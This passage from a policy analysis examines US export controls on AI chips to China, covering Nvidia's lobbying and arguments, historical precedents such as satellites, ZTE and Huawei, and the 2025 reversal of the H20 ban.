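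Both Republicans and Democrats in Congress oppose chip sales to China. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, says he has warned the administration from the start about smuggling and remote access (Reuters, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, has pressed Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table. In December 2026, after a 12-hour interview, the Republican chair of a House committee accused Huang of "willful blindness" and said Huang had recanted his position on chip smuggling (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026). Think tanks such as the Institute for Progress and FDD give these politicians estimates and arguments.

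Nvidia has better arguments that deserve more attention, but it has sometimes dismissed this opposition as a fringe. When Congress considered making chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers first, the company blamed "A.I. doomers" for the rules, although Republicans had proposed them (*Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China*).

### Does revenue from China pay for American research?

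The industry argues that a ban on sales to China takes money away from American research and may give it to Chinese rivals for theirs. Designing a chip costs a great deal, but a company pays for the design only once, so each extra chip it sells helps pay for the next design. In August 2025, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, made a broader version of the claim, telling investors that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy", Gordon reported.

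The best evidence for the industry comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to American suppliers when BIS put their Chinese customers on one of its lists of restricted buyers. They matched 732 listed Chinese companies, universities and other institutions with supplier data, then compared the affected suppliers with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry. Because the comparison firms also exported to China, the 2018–2019 trade war should have hit both groups alike.

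When BIS announced the listings, the affected suppliers' shares fell 2.5 per cent relative to their expected return, a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in all. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks tightened their lending to them. The suppliers also stopped selling to some unlisted Chinese customers, probably because they feared that those customers would pass the goods on. Over the following three years, they did not replace their lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

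The industry is right that export controls hurt the firms that have to obey them. The link between that harm and cuts in research is weaker. Capital spending did not fall significantly, which Crosignani and colleagues take as a sign that the controls did not much change the firms' long-term opportunities. Research is also a long-term investment, so one might expect it to hold up for the same reason, though a firm short of money could still cut it.

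Nvidia is also a poor match for the average firm in the study, which covers many industries and mostly predates the AI boom. In the quarter after the H20 ban, Nvidia still made a profit of $26.4 billion after paying for its research, so it isn't setting its research budget by how much cash it has.

A better version of the argument concerns incentives rather than cash, since research on a new chip is worth more if the company can sell the chip in a larger market. But even Huang's $50 billion a year from China would enlarge Nvidia's market by only about a tenth. And Nvidia finished designing the H200 long ago, so permission to sell it in China rewards research already done. Permission to sell China every future chip would encourage more research, but few politicians want that. The argument is stronger for the makers of chip factory equipment, which depend far more on China, though loosening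 controls on AI chips would not directly help them.

### Do sales keep Chinese developers dependent?

Huang's favourite argument rests on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which most AI developers use and which becomes more useful as more people use it. He said in October 2025 that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that it would be a mistake not to have them build on American technology, according to Fortune (2025). If they do build on it, their programs and models will run best on American chips, and customers in other countries who adopt those models will want American chips too.

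Huang defended this view in April 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Jensen Huang*, which spent almost forty minutes on China. According to Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Makes the Case for Selling Chips to China* (2026), he said it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if the next model from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, ran best on Huawei's chips. He cited telecoms as a warning, since American exports of network equipment collapsed as Huawei rose.

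Patel objected that selling in China had not locked Chinese customers into Tesla's cars or Apple's phones. Huang replied that computing is different. He pointed to x86 and ARM, the families of processor instructions used in most personal computers and phones, which have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. Ray Data Co's *Jensen Huang Fires Back on China Chip Ban* (2026) reports that he also claimed a country that gives up a computing market cannot get back in.

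The telecoms example does not support him very well. Huawei became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment in 2012, and the United States did not put it on the list of restricted buyers until 2019, so it overtook its American competitors while they were still free to sell to China. Open trade may not prevent Huawei's rise in AI chips either.

Patel made a more damaging point in the same interview. He said that about 60 per cent of Nvidia's revenue comes from five giant cloud companies, all of which can write their own low-level software instead of relying on Nvidia's. He added that two of the three best AI models, Claude and Gemini, were arguably trained on Google's TPU chips. Huang answered that Nvidia's chips are more flexible, and that developers want to write for a platform many others already have. That is a good argument for a small company or a university laboratory, but the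 largest developers have enough engineers to switch, and some have already done so.

China's leading AI companies are more like those large developers than like a university laboratory. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model with a feature that optimises it for Chinese-made chips. So lock-in is probably real for the many smaller Chinese developers but weak for the few companies whose models would matter most if China broke an AI agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* takes a harsher view of the interview, describing Huang as an unreliable narrator promoting his company's interests.

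But if Huang is right and sales do create dependence, a threat to cut off chips would worry Beijing more, which should help deter a breach. Carrying out the threat, however, would push Chinese developers towards Huawei and use up the dependence that made the threat effective. Huang's argument therefore strengthens the case for a deal with a snapback clause, but it also gives officials who value dependence for its own sake a constant reason not to use the clause.

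### Do the lost sales go to Huawei?

Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China, and that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea. He still held this view in December 2026. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his argument that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. A company with a guaranteed home market can use its profits to improve its chips and then compete abroad.

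Crosignani and colleagues found some of this substitution in their data. The Chinese firms on the lists replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from suppliers in other countries that American rules did not cover. These included ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, until the Dutch government restricted its exports under American pressure.

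For AI chips, however, much of the demand went to chips rented abroad or smuggled in, which together supply almost half of Chinese AI companies' computing power, according to Institute for Progress estimates. Nvidia probably made most of those chips, so the official fall to zero overstates how much business Huawei gained. Huang's argument will become stronger if enforcement improves, because customers who lose access to rented or smuggled chips may turn to Huawei.

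If Huawei already sells every AI chip it can make, it can't serve that customer, and an H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power without displacing a Huawei chip. If Huawei has chips to spare, the H200 takes a sale from it. Huang told Patel that manufacturing bottlenecks never last more than two or three years, because suppliers expand once they see the demand. By that reasoning, controls that guarantee demand for Huawei's chips should lead to more of them by about 2030 at the latest. But he was describing TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips and can buy any machine it wants. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, is unlikely to expand as fast, because the US presumes denial of export licenses for equipment needed only for the most advanced chips, and Dutch limits restrict its options further.

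These limits also explain why some opponents want to keep controls on both chips and chipmaking equipment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the United States should sell China neither. A ban on chips alone gives Huawei customers without limiting its output. If equipment is banned too, Huawei can't make enough chips to fully supply those customers.

The argument about Huawei is hard to reconcile with the one about dependence. Selling Nvidia's chips will not create much dependence if Huawei's can easily replace them. If Huawei's are far worse, refusing to sell Nvidia's deprives China of a lot of computing power, which is the purpose of the controls. Huang can consistently argue that Huawei is behind today and will catch up if it has the market to itself, but he would then be conceding that controls work in the short run.

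### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

The industry's remaining claim is that if China is cut off from American chips, its government will spend whatever it takes to do without them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls*, published soon after the H20 ban, Huang argues that the American approach puts America's long-term control at risk.

Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing published in 2015, aimed for much greater self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The 2022 controls surely made that goal more urgent, but nobody can observe what China would have spent on it without them.

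Beijing did not welcome American chips when Washington relented, which suggests that US controls were not its only reason for seeking self-sufficiency. Within weeks of the July 2025 reversal on the H20, Gordon reported, Chinese officials were pressing companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips. The officials cited concerns about back doors, which Nvidia denies building. After Washington approved the H200 as well, Beijing held up large-scale imports.

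Huang's defenders could answer that Washington taught Beijing this lesson in 2022, and that no sensible government would rely on a supplier that had cut it off before. That is a fair point about the past, but it undermines the case for selling chips now. If Beijing has stopped trusting the supply, more sales will do little to slow its own chip programme.

Even if controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, they have not necessarily failed. Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, judged that the controls are holding back Chinese AI, and both effects could be real. Controls may leave China with less computing power for several years and a better chip industry after that. How one weighs these effects depends largely on when one expects AI to matter most. Someone who expects the next three years to be decisive will accept a stronger Huawei in 2032, while someone who expects a contest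 lasting decades will not, and might agree with Huang even without a financial stake in Nvidia.

### Persuasion or capture?

An official is captured when he serves the industry he is supposed to regulate instead of serving the public. A persuaded official tries to serve the public and believes the industry is right. Both approve the sales, so approval alone does not show whether an official is captured or persuaded. In the inequality from the first section, capture raises w, the political weight of the companies' revenue, while persuasion lowers S, the security gain officials expect from a cut-off.

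The difference between capture and persuasion matters most when revenue is small. With the invented numbers used earlier and $5 billion of revenue, the right-hand side of the inequality is $6.75 billion and the security gain is $12 billion, so the government acts. Lobbying could prevent this by capture alone only if it raised w from 0.3 to 1.35. Officials would then mind the loss of a dollar of company revenue more than a direct cost of a dollar, which is hard to believe of any government. Nvidia could instead persuade them that the gain from a cut-off is $6 billion rather than $12 billion. With $20 billion of revenue, a w of just 0.15 would be enough to stop the government from acting. Nvidia's licensed sales to China are small and have stopped for now, so its arguments are probably a bigger obstacle than its revenue.

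The two kinds of official would also respond to different things after a breach. A captured official would become more willing to act if Nvidia could sell the chips to someone else, or if helping the company became a political embarrassment. Neither would change a persuaded official's view of security, but the breach itself might, depending on which argument had persuaded him. An official who thought that dependence on American chips would keep China in line would have evidence that he was wrong. One who thought that a cut-off would hand the market to Huawei would still think so, because the breach doesn't change Huawei's prospects.

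Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, report that Huang has largely convinced Trump and Lutnick on national security grounds, arguing that selling China weaker chips discourages it from developing alternatives and keeps it dependent. Huang appears to have persuaded them on the merits. One way to test this is to look at a decision where his argument and Nvidia's interests diverge, such as whether to tolerate the diversion of advanced chips to China. Nvidia earns money on those chips too, but Huang's argument covers weaker chips that Washington has approved and gives no reason to tolerate diversion.

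Such a decision came up in 2026. According to Caputo and Curi's sources, Trump approved action in May, August and November against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips, which fits a president who had accepted Huang's argument but nothing beyond it. Lutnick repeatedly held the action up. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reports that critics asked whether his friendship with Huang had weakened his oversight. In the Oval Office, he justified the delay by saying the measures would "start a trade war with China". If he meant it, he was worried about Chinese retaliation, C in the inequality, and was neither captured nor applying Huang's theory.

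Friendship and frequent contact also blur the distinction. A commerce secretary who hears from Nvidia's lawyer several times a day may come to sincerely believe arguments he would have questioned if he had heard from the other side as often. He would be persuaded, but only because of the company's access. It is unclear how much of this happened with Lutnick. The account rests on six unnamed sources, some of whom may have been arguing against him, and a Commerce Department spokesperson denied part of it.

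## Before 2025, did lost sales stop Washington from tightening?

Lost sales sometimes delayed or weakened American controls before 2025 but did not reliably stop them. In 1998 Congress restored strict licensing for satellites over their manufacturers' objections, and in 2023 BIS barred two chips that Nvidia had designed for China. But in 2018 the government lifted a ban on supplies to the Chinese phone maker ZTE after three months. It also restricted Huawei but let American companies keep selling to it for years. Companies lobbied in most of these cases, though the ZTE reversal had more to do with bargaining with Beijing.

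### Satellites

The satellite dispute is the nearest precedent for cutting off chips after China breaks an AI agreement, because it began with a Chinese promise about missiles. In June 1991 President George H. W. Bush's administration imposed sanctions on China for transferring missile technology to Pakistan. Beijing then promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that limit missile exports, and Washington waived the sanctions in March 1992. Kan (2003), in *China*, a chronology for Congress, notes that China may have been supplying Pakistan again by November. Nine months later, in August 1993, the Clinton administration determined that China had shipped missile equipment and imposed new sanctions.

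Two days after this snapback, the aerospace industry's trade body asked the administration to weaken it. The State Department believed the sanctions covered all satellite exports, while the Commerce Department believed they covered none. After executives of two satellite makers, Hughes and Martin Marietta, complained, the White House reviewed which satellites the sanctions covered. In November President Clinton released two satellites that Commerce licensed but not five that State licensed. In January 1994, less than five months after imposing the sanctions, his administration exempted commercial communications satellites. In October 1994 it agreed to waive the remaining sanctions in return for a more specific promise from China on missiles.

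C. Michael Armstrong, who ran Hughes at the time, later described his campaign at a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, *An Industry View of the Satellite Export Licensing Process* (1999). He said China had cancelled two Hughes satellites worth about $100 million, along with a preliminary agreement that might have brought in over $1 billion, and had given the work to a German company. Hughes was already laying off thousands because of defence cuts. Armstrong raised this with Clinton at a televised meeting in December 1993, then went to see the defence secretary, the director of the CIA and more than a dozen other officials and members of Congress. He told them that a communications satellite was a commercial product and no threat to national security, and he recalled nobody disagreeing. Lobbying clearly mattered here, though it is hard to say whether concern about jobs or Armstrong's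 argument about security had more influence.

Armstrong also wanted to move satellite licensing from State, which treated satellites as munitions, to Commerce. GAO's *Export Controls* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, explains why satellite makers supported this. Commerce had clear deadlines and told companies more about why it refused a licence. Some sanctions applied only to State's munitions list, so the move would exempt satellites from those sanctions. State could also revoke a licence after work on a contract had begun, whereas new foreign policy controls at Commerce generally did not apply to contracts it had already licensed. The companies therefore wanted protection from future restrictions as well as easier sales.

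Clinton approved the transfer in March 1996, five months after his secretary of state, Warren Christopher, had decided to keep State's licensing role. In the newspaper article *Satellite Exports*, Christopher (1998) denied that Clinton had overruled him. Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department* describes the motive for the transfer as chiefly commercial, but adds that the administration used satellite business as an incentive for China to tighten its controls on missile exports.

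### Congress takes the relief back

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral exploded after liftoff. Insurers wanted outsiders to confirm the cause, so a Loral-led committee that included Hughes engineers reviewed the Chinese investigation. A draft of the committee's report went to Chinese officials without an American licence. Air Force analysts reportedly concluded that the two companies had helped China improve the guidance of its ballistic missiles. In April 1998 the New York Times revealed that the Justice Department was investigating them.

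The following month the House of Representatives voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. RCR Wireless' *Satellite Industry Lobbies Congress to Kill Provision in Defense Bill* reports that Motorola, Loral and Hughes lobbied against the ban. House and Senate negotiators removed the ban but kept a provision that returned satellite licensing to the State Department. Clinton signed the bill in October 1998 although he "strongly opposed" the licensing change.

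The White House then reportedly drafted an order that would have given Commerce a continuing role in satellite licensing. The chairmen of six congressional committees wrote to Clinton warning against it. State's plan, published in January 1999, let Commerce comment on applications but not veto them.

As Arms Control Today observed, the Loral and Hughes affair happened before Commerce took over satellite licensing, so the transfer did not cause it. Congress reversed the transfer anyway, which suggests that a scandal can win votes for a control that would not have prevented it.

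### What the satellite makers lost

American companies' share of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue fell from an average of 63 per cent in 1996 to 1999 to an average of 40 per cent in 2000 to 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commercial Space Industry and Launch Market*. The industry blamed much of the decline on the 1998 law. European manufacturers had begun to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no parts covered by the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations. In a government survey published in 2007, American space companies said they had lost $2.35 billion of foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems, about 1 per cent of the industry's revenue.

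Hoffner argues in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020) that the controls get too much of the blame for the fall in the American share of the satellite business. The share fell most in the early 2000s, when the dot-com crash was hurting the whole industry. The first ITAR-free satellite did not add to European revenue until 2005, because the industry's figures count revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. By 2013 the American share had risen to 69 per cent, with satellites still under the State Department's rules.

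Hoffner's point about timing is convincing for worldwide sales. Even Satellite Today (2000), a trade publication that thought the controls were hurting the industry, conceded that it might be impossible to say how much of the decline they had caused. The loss of Chinese customers is easier to attribute to the controls. The Space Review counted more than six Chinese orders that went to European and Israeli suppliers after 1999, and put the cost to the US economy at $1.5 billion to $3 billion. China also developed its own satellite, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela, much as Jensen Huang now expects Huawei to do with AI chips.

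Despite these losses, commercial satellites remained under State Department control until 2014, and when they returned to the Commerce Department, Congress kept the ban on selling them to China.

### ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE admitted to breaking American sanctions by selling equipment containing American technology to Iran and North Korea. It agreed to a $1.19 billion penalty and a ban on buying from American suppliers, which BIS suspended as long as ZTE kept to the terms of the settlement. This closely resembled a snapback clause, because both sides had agreed on the punishment before ZTE broke the terms.

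Fortune (2018) reported that ZTE violated the settlement and then lied about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security activated the ban on 15 April 2018, according to its records. Within four weeks ZTE had suspended its main operations because it had no other source for many of its components.

On 13 May Trump announced on Twitter that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business because "Too many jobs in China lost." The next day, after critics asked why Chinese jobs were an American priority, he added that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies. He also mentioned a larger trade deal and his relationship with Xi, according to the politics site Good Authority.

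American suppliers did have money at stake. Reuters' *China's ZTE paid over $2.3 billion to U.S. exporters last year* (2018) took that figure from a senior ZTE official, who spoke two days before Trump's first tweet. The money went to 211 exporters, an average of about $11 million each, although Qualcomm, Broadcom, Intel and Texas Instruments each received more than $100 million. Some of these companies could expect to sell more parts to ZTE's competitors if ZTE collapsed.

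Bargaining with Beijing explains the reversal better. China had demanded action on ZTE in trade talks, and Trump called his intervention a personal favour to Xi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump’s deal with China’s ZTE untouched* (2018). He also wanted Chinese help with North Korea.

Under a new settlement in June, ZTE had to change its management, pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in escrow. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) called the penalties the harshest ever imposed in such a case, but BIS lifted the ban in July, three months after ZTE lost access to American parts.

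### The Senate tries to restore the ban

Senators Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, wrote an amendment to the annual defence bill that would restore the restrictions on ZTE if Trump lifted them, according to *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, from Van Hollen's office. The Senate passed the bill with the ban in it by 85 votes to 10 in June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act*. The vote was on the whole bill, so it doesn't show that 85 senators would have fought the president over ZTE.

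The House version only stopped the government from buying ZTE's products. In July negotiators from both chambers adopted that weaker approach and dropped the ban. Members of Congress and their staff gave several explanations:

- The White House lobbied heavily against the ban, according to Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China’s ZTE* (2018).
- Restoring the ban would have cost the government money. Inside Defense quotes the estimate of the Congressional Budget Office, which prices legislation: the government would have to return what ZTE had already paid, and further payments would become less likely. Foreign Policy put the sum at $1.3 billion.
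- Marco Rubio, a Republican senator who wanted the ban, said his colleagues had given it up to get a deal on stricter screening of foreign investment.

The budget problem was real but probably not decisive. One congressional source told Foreign Policy that Democrats had been "happy to use CBO as cover" and that Congress could have found the money elsewhere. Still, the problem shows how a payment to the government can become an argument against reimposing a control. None of these explanations involves lobbying by ZTE's American suppliers, although they may well have lobbied quietly.

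### Huawei

Huawei bought about $11 billion of parts from American companies in 2018, nearly five times what ZTE had bought in 2017. In May 2019 BIS added Huawei to the Entity List of foreign buyers that American companies need a licence to supply, with a policy of denying applications by default. Days later BIS issued a temporary general licence that let companies keep existing Huawei networks and phones running. It was supposed to last 90 days, but BIS kept extending it until August 2020.

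Intel, Qualcomm and the Semiconductor Industry Association lobbied to keep selling Huawei ordinary parts that it could also buy elsewhere. Some suppliers also worked out that the rules did not cover many of the chips they made abroad, and resumed shipping those without a licence. Trump and Xi agreed in Osaka in June 2019 to resume trade talks, and Trump then said that American companies could sell to Huawei again. BIS began to grant individual licences that November. The companies and Beijing were asking for much the same thing, so it is hard to know which of them persuaded Trump.

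Washington still tightened controls in 2020, when BIS extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. This cut Huawei off from TSMC, its main source of advanced chips. But BIS also licensed Intel to supply Huawei with laptop processors and Qualcomm to supply it with chips for 4G phones, though not for 5G ones. Officials may have drawn the line there because they feared Huawei's 5G business more than its laptops, but doing so also preserved a lot of American revenue.

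BIS approved 113 licences worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in 2021. BIS said companies use only about half the licences they get. If half the value went unused and the rest was spread over the usual four-year licence term, sales would be a little under $8 billion a year, not far below the 2018 level.

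Intel and Qualcomm kept their licences to supply Huawei until May 2024, when BIS revoked them. The month before, Huawei had launched a laptop with a new Intel processor and advertised it for AI, and Republicans in Congress had demanded to know why Intel was allowed to supply the chip. Intel told investors that its revenue for the quarter would still be within its forecast range of $12.5 billion to $13.5 billion, though below the midpoint. Qualcomm had already expected its sales to Huawei to end, because Huawei now had its own 5G phone chip.

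So BIS waited until sales to Huawei no longer mattered much to the companies, and by then ending those sales also did less harm to Huawei. The industry was also divided by then. AMD had never received a licence like Intel's and had lost most of its Huawei laptop business to Intel as a result, so it had little reason to defend the licensing arrangement.

### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia cut the A100's data rate from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, left its processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

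In July 2023 the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm argued in Washington against further limits, and the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly asked the administration to hold off. On 17 October BIS dropped the limit on data exchange and set new ones based on processing power, which Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips both exceeded. Six days later it told Nvidia that the ban applied immediately, not after 30 days as planned.

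The ban put up to $5 billion of Nvidia's Chinese orders at risk, more than twice what ZTE had spent with all its American suppliers in 2017, but Nvidia could sell many of the chips to other customers. The Biden administration also had no trade deal with Beijing for the ban to upset, and it regarded slowing Chinese AI as a security goal in itself. Any one of these reasons might have been enough for the administration to go ahead despite the lost sales.

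In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get round the limits, she would "control it the very next day". BIS had taken eleven months to restrict Nvidia's A800, and it left the company's next design for China, the H20, on sale until 2025.

### Comparing the cases

Satellites have two rows in the table because Washington first loosened the controls and then tightened them again. The revenue figures mix annual sales with orders, so they are only a rough guide.

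| Case | Revenue at stake | Time to reversal | Trigger | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite sanctions, 1993 | Over $1bn of possible orders, by Hughes's account | Exemption after less than 5 months | Industry lobbying | President |
| Satellite licensing, 1996 | $1.06bn of overseas sales in 1998 | Relief ended by law after 2 years 7 months | Loral and Hughes affair | Congress |
| ZTE, 2018 | $2.3bn a year | Ban lifted after 3 months | Xi's appeal to Trump | President; Congress gave way |
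| Huawei, 2019 | About $11bn a year | Main remaining licences revoked after 5 years | Laptop with an Intel chip | BIS |
| A800 and H800, 2023 | Up to $5bn of orders | Gap closed after 11 months | Nvidia's redesigned chips | BIS |

The 1998 satellite figure is a Commerce Department one, from RCR Wireless' *Satellite export may shift back to Commerce*.

The four cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how often Washington gives way. They also leave out any controls that companies persuaded officials to drop before announcing them, so they may make lobbying look weaker than it is.

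China revenue does not predict lobbying success well. ZTE's suppliers had less revenue at stake than Nvidia but were at least as successful. The companies mostly won partial concessions, such as an exemption, a set of licences or a weaker clause in a bill. After a Chinese breach, chipmakers might therefore ask for exceptions to a new ban instead of opposing it outright, and enough exceptions would leave the ban with little effect.

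Visible events helped those who wanted tighter controls. A newspaper investigation preceded the satellite law, and anyone could see that Huawei's laptop had an Intel processor. A Chinese breach of an AI agreement might be much harder to see. If the evidence were disputed intelligence about what a data centre was computing, chipmakers and Beijing could both call for more time to investigate.

Imposing a penalty was also easier than keeping it. Washington punished a broken promise in 1993 and again in 2018, and both times it lifted much of the penalty within five months. China could get through a chip cut-off of that length by using the chips it already had. Washington would have to keep the ban in place month after month, under pressure from companies losing sales and from a Chinese government with other things to offer.

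Congress can overrule a president who gives way, but it did so only in 1998, when Republicans controlled Congress and the president was a Democrat. In 2018 Republicans again controlled Congress, but they would have had to overrule a president of their own party on a deal he had personally made with Xi.

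## Why was the 2025 ban on H20 sales reversed within three months?

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, and by 14 July it had promised to grant the licences. The ban lasted about as long as the one on supplying ZTE. Trade talks probably made it negotiable, because China was holding back rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers needed. Jensen Huang probably helped get it reversed by persuading Trump that lifting it would do little harm. The evidence doesn't clearly separate these two causes, and the officials involved contradicted one another and sometimes themselves.

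### From the dinner to the ban

Two sources told NPR that the administration had been preparing limits on the H20 for months and was ready to impose them in the second week of April. They said the White House put the plan on hold after Huang attended the Mar-a-Lago dinner and Nvidia promised new investment in American data centres. The story, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025), came out on 9 April and was carried by The Public's Radio.

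On the same day, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence after all. The official reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer (Nvidia, 2025). On 14 April officials added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nvidia said that day that it planned to build up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

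Nvidia first expected to write off up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20s and parts it had agreed to buy, but it booked $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the restriction and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It later sold some of the leftover H20s outside China, which added $180 million to its results, according to Fortune (2025). The government treated AMD's MI308 the same way, and AMD (2025) booked about $800 million in charges.

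### From the ban to the licences

American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. After London, Washington agreed to lift some export controls, and Beijing agreed to ease its restrictions on some rare earths. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the deal was "signed and sealed", but Zafar noted in *US-China Trade Deal “Signed and Sealed,” Says Lutnick* that it was unclear whether the deal covered Nvidia's chips.

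Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July. Four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. AMD received similar assurances about the MI308. On 15 July the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the White House AI adviser David Sacks and Lutnick defended the decision in interviews.

BIS issued no licences for the next three weeks, which frustrated Nvidia. Huang met Trump again on 6 August, and BIS began issuing them within two days, according to a Financial Times account relayed by The Sun (Malaysia). An American official confirmed the first licences to Reuters on 8 August (*US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China, official says*, 2025). Huang had reportedly agreed at the 6 August meeting to give the government a share of the revenue, which the government set at 15 per cent, according to DW.

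If lobbying caused the reversal, it should have followed Huang's meetings closely and depended little on what Beijing did. If the ban was lifted as a concession in trade talks, Washington should have lifted other recent controls with it, and Beijing should have wanted it gone. If officials had changed their minds about keeping China on American chips, they should have been able to say what had changed since April, and they should have held their new view after the trade talks ended.

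### Did Washington trade the ban for minerals?

Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal covering rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers were short of. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, as Gulf Daily News reported. Bessent called the ban "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", and Sacks said the reversal was part of the overall trade negotiation (Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025)).

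A month earlier, in June, Bessent had told a Senate subcommittee the opposite, that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified that month that the bureau based its controls on national security and foreign policy, not on gaining leverage in trade talks. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) published a letter accusing the administration of misleading Congress either in April or in July. But officials could have imposed the ban for security reasons and later decided to trade it away, which would clear Kessler of misleading Congress but would not reconcile Bessent's two statements.

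Officials' claim that the ban was a bargaining chip from the start is hard to believe. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that they first made it in July. If NPR's sources were right, the restriction was in preparation months before the April trade fight. In January, the chairman of the House China committee and its senior Democrat had also asked the administration to control the H20. The trade fight may still have determined the timing. The letter to Nvidia went out on the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 per cent, shortly after China put seven rare earths under export control.

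The lifting of US limits on chip-design software is better evidence for the trade explanation than anything the officials said. Washington had imposed those limits that spring. By 3 July the Commerce Department had told the main software companies that it was lifting them, apparently under the framework from Geneva and London, according to The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*. In June, Lutnick had described such measures as a response to slow deliveries. CNN quoted him as saying, "When they didn't deliver the rare-earth magnets, we put on our countermeasures." None of the software companies' chief executives seems to have had access like Huang's, so bargaining with Beijing could apparently remove a technology control without such access.

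The H20 ban came before the Geneva talks, so it can't have been a response to China breaking promises it made there. The ban also outlasted the software limits by about eleven days, and officials didn't promise to lift it until after Huang's visit. If the London deal had already covered the H20, officials would have had no obvious reason to wait.

### What did Huang's lobbying add?

The timing fits the lobbying explanation well. The Democrats' letter cites a New York Times report that Trump made the decision by the end of an hour-long meeting with Huang. If so, he did not wait for the usual review by other departments. The Financial Times also credited Huang with changing Trump's mind.

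Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said of Trump, "I don't think I changed his mind," in Beijing two days after the announcement of the reversal, Fortune (2025) reported. His denial is weak evidence either way, because a chief executive who needs a president's goodwill has little to gain by claiming to have swayed him.

The August licences are harder to explain by trade bargaining. Washington had already promised them, yet BIS issued them only after Huang went back to the White House. He may have sped up a slow bureaucracy. Or the government may have been withholding the licences until it secured a share of the revenue, in which case the second meeting is better evidence that Huang paid for access to the Chinese market than that he had influence.

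Huang had dined at the president's club and promised a great deal of American investment, but the administration still banned H20 sales in April, which suggests that his access was not enough by itself. Over the next three months he travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted White House officials who favoured global business, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*. The United States was also short of magnets during those months. Huang's further lobbying and the shortage both came between the ban and its reversal in July, so the dates alone don't show which mattered more.

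The government also lifted the ban on AMD's chip, which shows that the decision was about a class of chips and was not simply a favour to Huang. But this doesn't rule out a wish to help him, because a government with that aim would have found it awkward to lift the ban on Nvidia's chip and keep it on a rival's.

### Had officials changed their minds?

Bessent said in July that the H20 could be sold if Huawei already had an equivalent chip, which he suggested it did. He worried that Huawei would otherwise build a "digital Belt and Road", with other countries relying on Chinese chips as some already rely on Chinese-built ports and railways. Lutnick made Huang's argument about dependence more bluntly, saying he wanted to sell the Chinese enough that their developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Quartz).

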